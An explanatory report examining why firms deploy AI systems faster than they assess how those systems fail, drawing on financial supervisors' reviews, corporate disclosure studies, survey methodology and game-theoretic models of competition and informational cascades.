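# Executive overconfidence in deploying AI: why firms adopt systems faster than they can assess how they fail

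## The decision to deploy AI, and what assessing failure involves

Deployment means putting an AI system to work on real tasks, customers or records, rather than just trying it out. The firm that does this is the deployer, and it is usually a different company from the developer, which built the system. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers is a deployer, and so is a hospital that uses a language model to draft letters.

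Many firms deploy AI systems before they know how those systems fail. In late 2025, APRA, the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, looked closely at a group of large firms. All of them were adopting AI, but their assurance (independent checks that a system and its controls work as claimed) was "not keeping pace with the scale, speed and complexity of AI" (APRA, 2026). Executive overconfidence is only one of several possible causes, though it is a popular explanation. Telling the causes apart requires knowing who decided what, when, and on what information.

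### The steps of the decision

The example insurer, an invented firm, has 50,000 conversations a month with customers about their claims. It is considering an AI agent, a system that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages, changing records or paying money. The agent would answer questions about claims and pay small claims without a person approving each payment. The insurer would buy the agent from a supplier, and the agent would run on a hosted model, which the developer keeps on its own computers and makes available over the internet. The plan is plausible, since APRA found firms already trying out or introducing AI in claims triage and customer interaction.

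The insurer first decides whether to adopt now or wait a year and learn from others. It then forecasts what the agent will save and what its mistakes will cost. When it buys the agent, it settles who the supplier is and what the supplier must disclose. It tests the agent, probably with a pilot, a limited trial before general release. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides whether to approve the release. After that, the insurer monitors the agent for as long as it runs. Firms can take these steps out of order, but the order matters. If the chief executive announces a launch date before the pilot has started, the people running the pilot know which result the firm wants.

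Some regulators now want the assessment to cover every stage. Singapore's central bank expects financial firms to manage AI risks across a system's life cycle, under guidelines issued in October 2026 that take effect in October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The draft of the guidelines covered testing, human oversight, monitoring and change control, according to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Firms are also responsible for AI that third parties develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

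### What a failure assessment asks

A failure mode is a particular way in which a system goes wrong, with its cause, frequency and harm. For example, an AI agent might pay a claim twice when the customer opens a second conversation about it. Somebody can look for that failure, count it and fix it, whereas "the agent makes mistakes" is too vague to be a failure mode. Failure assessment is the work of finding out, before and after release, which failure modes a system has, how often they occur and how much harm they do.

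Engineers assess failure with a standard routine called failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a product can fail, score each for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the scores to get a priority number. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes software that now helps fill in these scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the routine to AI and includes a wide range of causes, such as a changed interface in a connected tool, unclear rules for passing a case to a person, and staff who trust automated output too readily. On this view, the insurer has to assess the agent together with the claims department around it.

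A firm needs to estimate separately how often each kind of failure happens and how much it costs. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 conversations a month and overpays by $100 in one of every 500. Those 100 errors cost $10,000 a month. Suppose that in one conversation in 10,000 it also wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for a $20,000 claim has passed. Those five errors cost $100,000 a month, ten times as much, but a pilot of a few hundred conversations would probably not include one.

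In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the same arithmetic to score the safety of agents, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can still have a good average. On a simulated airline service desk, where agents handled bookings and refunds, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The test had only 26 tasks and another AI model judged the violations, so the finding is only suggestive, but it directly concerns the kind of work the insurer wants its agent to do.

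How soon anyone notices an error depends on who loses by it. An underpaid customer may complain, but an overpaid one probably won't, and the customer told that a deadline has expired may believe it. Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. The insurer can reopen a claim next week, but it can't undo the months that a family spent in a house with no roof. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope of the harm, its reversibility, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could have detected the failure before harm occurred, though the ratings are the authors' own judgements rather than measurements. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one factor is also how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed, and harm to health,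 safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

### Why AI differs from ordinary software

APRA noticed that firms tended to treat AI risk as "just another technology". Ordinary software also fails, sometimes at great expense, but a conventional payments program that handles a test claim correctly today will generally handle the same claim correctly tomorrow if nobody changes the code or the data. Testers routinely rely on this consistency, which they can't do with an AI agent.

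The same request can produce different results. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on the same tasks, with deliberate randomness set to zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied from run to run. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because consistent failure is predictable. If an agent always fails on a certain kind of claim, the insurer can send those claims to a person, but if it gets them right four times in five, the insurer has no such rule for deciding which ones to send. Consistency was low across all the models. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose much faster, although the newest models broke far fewer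 rules.

In the same experiments, most models coped with broken tools and error messages, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. The latest models handled rephrasing modestly better. The insurer's customers will phrase their questions in thousands of ways, and any test script covers only a small sample of them.

A system's behaviour can also change after the test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes systems that pass at one point and later degrade, with no visible change to the firm's own code. The cause may be an update by the model's developer. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to hosted models and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now answering requests is the one in its safety evaluations.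 All nine offer dated or numbered versions, so a buyer can ask for a specific one. But some names don't refer to a fixed model. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has run several successive models under that name. Old versions also usually last only 12 to 18 months, according to *AI Assurance* (2026).

Even an AI product's developer can struggle to see what has changed in it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three separate product changes, which affected different users at different times. The underlying model had not changed, and firms that connected to it directly were unaffected. Anthropic wrote that its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce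 the problems at first. A deployer with far less access would have found it harder to identify the cause.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) argues that hosted models differ from other unpredictable outside services, which typically come with version numbers and a service agreement. The provider of a hosted model gives no specification of behaviour to test against, so the deployer has to write its own. In the paper's small trial, which ran 25 prompts three to five times each, some prompts produced answers that passed every check on one run and failed on another. One database function passed with a model one day and failed a security test the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced update, but chance could also explain the change, and a deployer in the same position couldn't tell which it was.

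A language model's errors are also harder to notice than a program crash. Models state invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, and evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became worse at spotting errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. When participants weren't told the right answers afterwards, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback after each question, the figures were 21% and 67%. The researchers had chosen hard questions and instructed the assistant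 to argue for wrong answers, so these numbers don't show how often people miss ordinary errors. They do suggest that people have trouble judging from a conversation alone whether to believe the assistant. A manager who reads the insurer's transcripts without checking the policies is in much the same position as the people who got no feedback.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them.

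Overestimation is believing that one's performance, control or prospects are better than they are. The insurer's head of claims overestimates if she expects the agent to settle 80% of conversations without help but it settles only 55%.

Overplacement is the mistaken belief that one is better than others. Directors overplace their firm when they think its ordinary controls are stronger than those of most competitors.

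Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, which leads people to give too narrow a range for an uncertain quantity. A finance director might be 90% sure that first-year savings will fall between $2.0 million and $2.2 million, when the available information would justify anything from a loss to $4 million. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

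Evidence that people are overconfident in one way doesn't show that they are overconfident in another, and they may even be underconfident in the other. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own results but also to believe, mistakenly, that they did worse than others. Moore and Healy explain that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, and more so when guessing about others. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and everyone scores 2. A typical player might guess that she scored 3 and the others scored 4, which overestimates her own score but ranks her too low. It is uncertain whether this carries over from quizzes to companies. If it does, an executive could be convinced that the firm is lagging behind its rivals and still overestimate how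 ready its own AI agent is.

People also tend to infer overconfidence from bad outcomes. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, observes that stories of people brought down by overconfidence rarely include any measurement of it beforehand. A loss alone doesn't show that a belief was mistaken. Suppose the insurer's operations chief correctly expects the agent to overpay 100 claims a month, and deploys it because she expects the savings on staff to cover the overpayments. She is not overconfident, even if the savings then fall short for reasons nobody could have foreseen. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes a similar point about young people, who seem to take more risks but may simply tolerate risk better. The operations chief's decision may still be a bad one, for instance if customers bear most of the cost.

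### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

A firm may release an AI system before assessing how it fails because its executives overestimate how good the system is or how certain their knowledge of it is. This is the only explanation that the word "overconfidence" fits. To test it, researchers need to compare forecasts that executives wrote down before release with what happened, across many deployments. Forecasts that erred mostly towards optimism would support the explanation, whereas errors in both directions would reflect ordinary uncertainty. It would also support the explanation if executives slowed down after seeing accurate failure rates.

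Firms may instead be adopting AI quickly as a sensible response to competition. APRA warns that businesses that fail to embrace AI may be left at a strategic disadvantage. This is a supervisor's opinion rather than a measurement, but it is not a fringe view. If competition explains the haste, executives' private estimates of the risk of failure should be roughly accurate, firms with few competitors should adopt AI more slowly, and firms that are rushing should welcome a rule that slows everyone equally.

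A third possibility is that the people who decide do not bear the losses. The savings improve this year's budget and the manager's bonus, while customers, other departments or a successor bear the losses from failures. Here too the private estimates may be accurate. Changing who bears the losses should change behaviour. Singapore's guidelines, which hold firms accountable for their suppliers' AI, would be a messy natural experiment because they also require better risk management. A fall in hasty releases after 2027 could come from either requirement.

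Another possible explanation for the gap is that adequate testing is slow or infeasible. Chishti and colleagues report that nobody yet has a good way to measure how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests covers, or to decide how many repeat runs are enough and where to set the pass mark. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of their nine providers had terms of service that forbid benchmarking or may discourage outside evaluation. If this is the main obstacle, we would expect even cautious firms with money and no close rivals to release systems they have only partly assessed, and the gap to narrow as tests become cheaper and suppliers disclose more. It is less clear whether APRA's finding that many risk and audit teams lack the skills to examine AI supports this explanation. Those skills may be scarce, or the firms may not have tried very hard to hire people who have them.

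Infeasible testing explains why a firm doesn't know how its system fails, but not why the firm releases it anyway. The insurer could let the agent answer questions and leave every payment to a person until the insurer knew more about how the agent fails. If it hands over the payments immediately, it has another reason, whether a mistaken belief, pressure from a rival, the fact that someone else's money is at stake, or a bet that it understands and is willing to lose.

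## How far adoption runs ahead of assessment

One insurer that hands over its payments too early doesn't show that the problem is common. To find out how common it is, a researcher would ideally take a large sample of AI systems and record when each went live, which failure modes the firm had looked for by then, and what it learned afterwards. Outsiders rarely see such records, but supervisors can ask for them, so supervisors' reviews are the best evidence. Public documents are weaker because companies choose what to put in them, and surveys are weaker still because usually nobody can check the answers.

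### What supervisors found inside firms

APRA based its April 2026 letter on an in-depth review of some of the largest banks, insurers and pension funds. It found that their boards were very interested in AI's potential to improve productivity and customer service, but many directors were still learning enough about the technology to challenge management on the risks. Boards also relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look hard enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. At the example insurer, the board might see a slide on how many conversations the agent can settle, but nothing about the five customers a month it wrongly tells that their deadline has passed.

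Below board level, most firms accepted that existing prudential standards covered AI, but few had turned this into working governance. APRA linked treating AI as just another technology to gaps across a system's whole life, including weak monitoring after release and weak control over changes. Firms also relied on checking a sample of cases at a single point in time, and a model update can make those results out of date. Few firms had continuous monitoring that would catch such a change quickly. Their contracts seldom specifically covered model updates, audit rights or notice of incidents, so they might not hear about the update.

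Some AI use had probably never been assessed. APRA found staff using AI tools outside the approved controls, and many firms relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards rather than on technical blocks that would have prevented it.

APRA's letter is strong evidence because APRA dealt with the firms directly and can take enforcement action against them. But it is imprecise, using "many", "few" and "some" without giving the number of firms or how many had each weakness. It also has no figures on harm to customers. APRA chose large firms and wrote the letter to point out common failings, so good practice gets little space. The letter shows that the gap exists in some large, closely supervised firms, but not how wide it is. Smaller firms have fewer risk staff and might do worse, though they may also use simpler systems.

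ASIC, which regulates how financial firms in Australia treat their customers, collected data on 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers for an earlier review, *Beware the gap* (2024). The data describe December 2023, when most firms were cautious. These firms mainly used AI to help staff make decisions and seldom to deal with consumers directly. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, made up only 5% of the uses already running but 22% of those in development.

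ASIC compared how much AI each firm used with how mature its governance was. Governance lagged behind use at two of the 23 firms, both fairly small and neither using generative AI. It roughly matched use at 17 firms and was ahead at four. The firms' plans were more worrying, because only one of the 14 that intended to use more AI within a year appeared to have upgraded its governance first. Nearly all of the 14 were upgrading it at the same time or still planning to.

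ASIC expected any gap to widen as adoption sped up. APRA's letter is consistent with that expectation but can't confirm it, because the two regulators examined different sets of firms and asked different questions, and APRA gave no figure to compare with ASIC's two in 23.

ASIC's case studies give more information about causes. One firm used a model to predict which borrowers would default, and could refuse people credit based on its scores. About ten months after release, a senior committee learned from an internal report that the firm had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the outside platform it ran on. The documentation was missing critical parts, monitoring was poor, and nobody could explain what drove an applicant's score. The firm used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one. Meanwhile, it planned to expand its use of AI and told ASIC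 that it would otherwise fall behind competitors.

Overconfidence might explain why this firm released the model, but it does not explain the months after the report well, because senior people then had a written account of the problems. The firm cited competition, which may be true but is also easier to admit to a regulator than neglect. Applicants stood to lose from a wrong score, which fits the explanation that the people who decide do not bear the losses.

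Several other firms considered only the risks to themselves. Some noted that a customer could contest a wrong output, but did not consider that the customer might give up on the transaction, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved. In the insurer's case, a customer who abandons a valid claim saves the firm money, so a review of its losses would never reveal the error.

Two more firms in the review had similar credit models. When an outside vendor recalibrated the scores at one of them, the firm noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing", and it kept no record of the change's effects. The other firm noticed unexpected scores in its routine weekly monitoring, traced the cause, checked for harm to consumers and found none. Adequate monitoring was therefore feasible for this kind of model. An agent that holds open-ended conversations is much harder to monitor than a credit score,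 so this is only limited evidence that firms could monitor such agents adequately.

European supervisors have seen a similar mix of caution and missing controls. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covered 13 banks in nine countries and focused on credit scoring and fraud detection. None of the banks used generative AI for either task. For credit scoring, they cited development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons. But few had automated tools for validating their models or an explicit fallback if the AI failed, and they relied instead on their usual model controls. These are the banks' own descriptions, and the ECB states that they are not a supervisory assessment.

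Pedro Machado, who represents the ECB on its supervisory board, said in a speech that many of the banks considered themselves well equipped both to benefit from AI and to manage its risks (Machado, 2026, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*). He thought they had some grounds for this, after decades of working with complex models under supervision. Yet supervisors kept finding responsibility for AI split between IT, data scientists, business lines and control staff, and risk frameworks that did not fully fit AI. Of all the supervisors' findings, this comes closest to evidence of overconfidence, because it compares what the banks believed with what someone else observed. It still falls well short of a test, because "well equipped" is too vague to turn out right or wrong and Machado gave no failure rates to compare it with.

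The European evidence on insurers is more reassuring. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds used generative AI, but most were still testing whether their ideas worked, the stage known as proof of concept. About 64% of the uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices. The other 36% were for customers, and most of those were also trials. An insurer whose AI agent pays claims without a person's approval would be well ahead of this group.

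EIOPA also found that 49% of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023. The share using generative AI was roughly 15 percentage points higher, so at least that share of the sample was using it without a dedicated policy, though their ordinary policies may have covered it. Neither figure measures whether insurers had assessed how their systems fail, because an insurer can have a policy without testing anything.

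British figures mostly measure adoption. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that 86% of financial firms used AI in the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The headline of Jakubowski's article suggests that few firms let AI trade autonomously. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that 53% of high-materiality systems, broadly the ones that matter most, included third parties' AI. Using third parties' AI makes assessment harder. But the survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, so firms with good results to report may have been more likely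 to take part. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) adds examples of good and poor practice, some from its supervisory work.

### What companies disclose

Supervisors ask financial firms about AI, but for most other industries researchers have to rely on what companies publish. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, checked whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledged any risks from AI.

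The researchers took the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and a person reviewed the evidence before deciding whether the company had acknowledged each risk. This was a low standard, because a company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, and did not have to describe any response. The researchers also invited companies to correct the record, and 16 replied.

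Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. Their estimate counts each of the 100 companies drawn at random from the other 900 as nine companies, so it implies that about 65 of those 100 acknowledged no risk (32 + 9 × 65 = 617 of 1,000).

The companies that did mention risks rarely mentioned unreliable performance, the risk that matters most to a failure assessment. Among the top 100, 41% mentioned discrimination, 18% acknowledged that an AI system might fail to perform reliably, and 6% mentioned people relying on AI too much. Among the top 1,000, an estimated less than 4% acknowledged that a system might be unreliable.

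The study can't show that most large companies are doing nothing about AI risks. Of the top 100, 68 named at least one risk and 71 reported some measure against AI risks, so at least three reported precautions without naming a risk. A company may say little because disclosure would help its competitors or attract criticism that silent companies avoid, and no common standard obliges it to list its AI risks. The researchers accept that they have probably underestimated how much companies do.

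Most of the silent companies among the largest 100 did have AI to report. The researchers classified 96 of the 100 as deployers, so at least 28 of the 32 silent companies were using AI in their operations or products. The documents don't show how thoroughly those 28 had tested their systems, if at all.

Disclosure is an equally poor guide to what companies do. A company's lawyers can add a paragraph about AI to the annual report without anyone in the business running a test. Deciding whether a passage acknowledges a risk also takes some judgement. When two people coded the same passages, their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a large deployer, supported the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the analysis.

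None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the risk that the study calls competitive dynamics, which means racing to develop or deploy AI at the expense of safety. This could equally mean that executives don't see the danger or that they are racing deliberately, since a company cutting corners to keep up with a rival would hardly say so in its annual report.

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies should state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. Outsiders could then ask whether those measures were any good. The existing voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, was revised in May 2026 but still allows a company to describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

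### How to read a governance survey

Many of the figures people quote about AI governance come from consultancies and technology companies. Deloitte, Grant Thornton and IBM have all surveyed organisations on the subject, and all three sell services or software that help firms govern AI. Their figures may still be accurate, since they have good access to executives and their clients want to know the answers. But these companies gain when readers believe the problem is widespread, and they decide which questions to ask, where to draw the line between good and bad governance, and which results to publicise.

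Survey results on AI governance depend heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose the example insurer has a written AI policy and has tried its agent on 500 conversations, but has never had an outside audit. It would truthfully answer yes if asked whether it has an AI policy, but no if asked whether its AI governance is fully mature or whether it is very confident of passing an independent audit. One survey would count it among the well-governed firms and another among the laggards, and neither would show whether anybody had checked if the agent pays claims twice.

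Survey answers like these can also count against overconfidence as the explanation. If executives tell a pollster that their governance is immature and deploy AI anyway, they aren't overconfident about their governance, because they know about the weakness and have some other reason to go ahead. Evidence of overconfidence would be, for instance, a large majority of executives who were sure of passing an audit and then failed it.

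The sample matters as much as the wording. Firms that have recently had a data breach will probably report weaker controls than firms in general, and a percentage of firms that use AI does not describe all firms. A more basic doubt is whether the respondents are executives at all. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, warn in *Firm Data on AI* that paid online surveys of particular groups, such as senior executives, can attract large numbers of impostors. They cite Chandler and Paolacci (2017), who put the share as high as 80%.

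A little dishonesty can produce such a high share. Say an online panel has 10,000 people, of whom 100 are senior executives, and only people who say they are executives can take a paid survey. All 100 executives say yes. If 4% of the other 9,900 also say yes to get the money, those 396 impostors make up 80% of the people who answer the questions about their company's AI governance. At the same rate of false answers, the share of impostors would be even higher if executives were rarer.

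Yotzov and colleagues avoided the problem by using panels run with central banks and a university. In the American and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone and confirm their position and company, and the executives are not paid to take part. Recruiting this way is expensive, and few commercial surveys could match it.

The 80% figure is an upper extreme and is not evidence about any particular vendor's survey. It is a reason to check whether a report explains how respondents were recruited, whether they were paid, and who verified their identities. If a report omits these details, its percentages are weak evidence about executives. The same is true of surveys that ask whether managers have overridden objections or bypassed a review.

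### How many firms use AI, and how deeply

Some careful measurements suggest that firms are adopting AI slowly, in which case assessment may have less to keep up with. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used 10-K filings, the annual reports that listed companies must submit to the securities regulator, to judge how far large American companies had adopted AI. The law forbids materially false statements in these filings, which should discourage hype. A language model read the passages about AI and scored each company from 1 (no sign of current adoption) to 5 (AI is deeply embedded and central to the firm's strategy and finances).

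In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, which requires AI in full production with explicit expectations of savings or revenue. The combined share was 21%, up from 5% in 2022. Technology companies made up two-thirds of the deep adopters, so deep adoption was rare in other sectors.

Some other estimates are several times higher, and others are lower. Yotzov and colleagues note that estimates from recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten.

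| Source | Firms covered | What counts as using AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, cited by Yu and colleagues | US businesses of all sizes | Used to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | October 2025 | 10% |
| US Census Bureau, cited by Yu and colleagues | US businesses of all sizes | Used in any business function in the past two weeks | April 2026 | 19.8% |
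| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 companies | In full production with expected financial results, or deeply embedded | 2025 | 21% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Firm currently uses AI, according to a senior executive | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey, cited by Yotzov and colleagues | Organisations | Used in at least one business function | 2025 | 88% |

The two Census figures come from the same survey. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether businesses used AI in producing goods and services to whether they used it in any business function. The new question also counted firms that used AI only for tasks such as marketing or bookkeeping. The reported adoption rate rose from 10% in October to 18% in December. Over the previous year it had risen by four percentage points, or about 0.7 points every two months, so nearly all of the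 jump came from the new wording.

Business size accounts for much of the remaining difference. The Census rate counts a corner shop and a national bank as one business each, and small businesses far outnumber large ones. According to Census figures cited by Saeri and colleagues, 22% of all US businesses used AI by August 2026, compared with 42% of those with at least 250 employees. The higher figure is more relevant to a question about executives and boards.

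The 69% can include firms that use AI only in shallow ways, such as having staff draft emails with a chatbot. The most common use in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues was generating text with a language model. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although they forecast larger effects to come. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week themselves. Widespread shallow use is compatible with the low scores that Yu and colleagues gave, since a chatbot for emails would not score a 4.

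By 2025, most large American companies outside the technology sector had not reported handing their operations over to AI, so these results count against the idea that executives everywhere are rushing to do so. Some companies may have held back because they could not yet assess the systems, as a careful firm would.

Slow adoption limits how many systems could do harm, but it doesn't close the gap, which depends on what a firm knows about the systems it has already released. A firm with one untested AI system has a wider gap than a firm with a hundred well-tested ones. Yu and colleagues' measure of adoption depth can also miss important systems. If the example insurer's annual report mentioned the claims agent but not the savings expected from it, the insurer would probably score 3 and count as a shallow adopter, even though the agent handled 50,000 conversations a month.

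The case for a gap therefore rests on the supervisors' reviews. They found large financial firms in Australia and Europe running AI with incomplete means of discovering its failures, and because the supervisors worked separately, the finding is unlikely to be one regulator's quirk. None of them measured what share of firms or systems this affects, and outside finance, disclosures and vendors' surveys can't supply that figure either. Supervisors also recorded missing controls far more often than beliefs. APRA reported what boards had failed to examine, but not what directors expected an examination to find. Apart from the confidence Machado noticed among the banks, the reviews contain little evidence that executives thought their systems safer than they were. The firm that kept its unexplained credit model running gave a different reason for wanting more AI, saying it feared falling behind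 its competitors.

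## Deciding when to adopt: competitors, fashion and the value of waiting

A firm may adopt AI early even if nobody there overestimates it. The fear of falling behind can be reasonable. If rivals are introducing the same technology, the launch date affects how much a system earns, and a firm may knowingly release it before testing is finished. Rivals' launches can also sway executives who aren't worried about losing customers. The launches look like evidence that the technology works, and an executive who holds out alone has more to explain if she turns out to be wrong. Boards and investors add to the pressure.

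### Racing a rival

Economists call it pre-emption when a firm moves early to take an advantage before a rival can. Suppose the example insurer and one rival are each deciding whether to test a claims agent for a year or launch it untested. If both test, each makes $10 million. If only one tests, the firm that launches early attracts the other's customers and makes $14 million, while the other makes $4 million. If both launch untested, neither gains an advantage, both run worse agents than they would have had after a year of testing, and each makes $7 million.

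| Profit in $ millions (insurer, rival) | Rival tests | Rival launches untested |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer tests | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Insurer launches untested | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

The insurer makes more money by launching than by testing, whichever its rival chooses. Launching earns it $14 million instead of $10 million if the rival tests, and $7 million instead of $4 million if the rival launches. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both launch and make $7 million each, when they could have made $10 million each by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though nobody in either firm has a mistaken belief about AI. A rule that made both firms test would earn each of them $3 million more.

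These figures leave out the cost of failures by untested agents. Suppose those failures cost a firm that launches without testing an average of $5 million. The insurer now makes $9 million by launching and $10 million by testing if its rival tests, and $2 million by launching and $4 million by testing if its rival launches. It should therefore test whatever its rival does, even though the rival can still take just as many of its customers. Launching is better in both cases only if the expected loss is below $3 million, and testing is better in both if it is above $4 million. Between those amounts, each firm does better by doing the opposite of the other. At $3.5 million, for example, launching earns more than testing if the rival tests ($10.5 million to $10 million), but less if the rival launches ($3.5 million to $4 million).

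Competition therefore can't justify an untested launch until someone has estimated the failure loss, and a firm can use the wrong figure for more than one reason. If customers bear $3 million of the $5 million, the firm loses only $2 million and launching pays again. If executives expect to lose $2 million when the true figure is $5 million, both firms launch and make $2 million each. Both situations look like a race from outside, and the executives would probably call them that too.

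Some evidence suggests that competition speeds up the use of AI. Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026) surveyed 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia for *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*. Organisations with the money and skills for AI tended to experiment with it more, and this link was stronger where executives reported more competitive pressure. But the findings rest on executives' own descriptions from a single country, and experimenting with AI is not the same as releasing it untested.

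Fear of losses, by contrast, can slow adoption. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that many firms hesitate to build AI deeply into their work because they can't predict what its failures would cost. They simulated 300 invented firms, using a language model to make the firms' decisions, and found that offering insurance against AI losses raised final adoption from 75% to 84%. A simulation can't show how real firms behave, but the result follows the same logic as the game above, in which a firm is more willing to launch when it expects to bear less of the loss.

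### Copying the firms that went first

A rival's launch may also seem informative, since the rival presumably looked into the technology before adopting it and may have learned something. In an informational cascade, each firm copies earlier ones and ignores its own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed that cascades can start even when everyone reasons correctly.

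In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A starts with a 51% chance of being better, and each person gets an equally reliable private hint. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that hint from her choice. It cancels out his own hint for B, leaving only the initial 51% odds, so he goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his hint, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position as he was. All 100 choose A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

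The same thing can happen to insurers. Suppose a new claims agent has an even chance of being worth adopting, and every insurer runs a small private pilot that is right two times in three. Insurers can see who has adopted the agent but not how the pilots went. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own pilot, which is also Banerjee's rule for ties.

An insurer called Alder has a good pilot of the agent and adopts it. Birch, which decides next, does the same. The example insurer can work out from these adoptions that both pilots went well, but its own pilot goes badly. A good pilot is twice as likely if the agent is worth adopting as if it isn't, so each good result doubles the odds that it is worth adopting and each bad one halves them. The odds start at 1 to 1, rise to 4 to 1 after the two adoptions, and fall to 2 to 1 after the insurer's own bad result. The agent still has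 a 67% chance of being worthwhile, so the insurer adopts it. It would also have adopted after a good pilot, so the next firm learns nothing from its decision and copies as well.

The crowd is wrong in one cascade in five, which can be shown by taking the firms in pairs. Both pilots in a pair give the right answer with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both give the wrong one with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Otherwise the two results cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree sets off the cascade, so the cascade is four times as likely to be right as wrong. This figure depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues have a firm with balanced evidence toss a coin, so Birch may have adopted only because of the toss. Under that rule, two cascades in seven are wrong.

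Either way, a firm that copies others is wrong less often than one that relies on a single pilot, which is wrong one time in three. But copying still wastes much of the information from other firms' pilots. If insurers published their pilot results as well as their decisions, a firm that followed the majority of 101 pilots would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The model also produces mistaken cascades of refusal, in which every insurer turns down a good agent because the first two did. Cascades explain why firms move together, which may be too early or too late.

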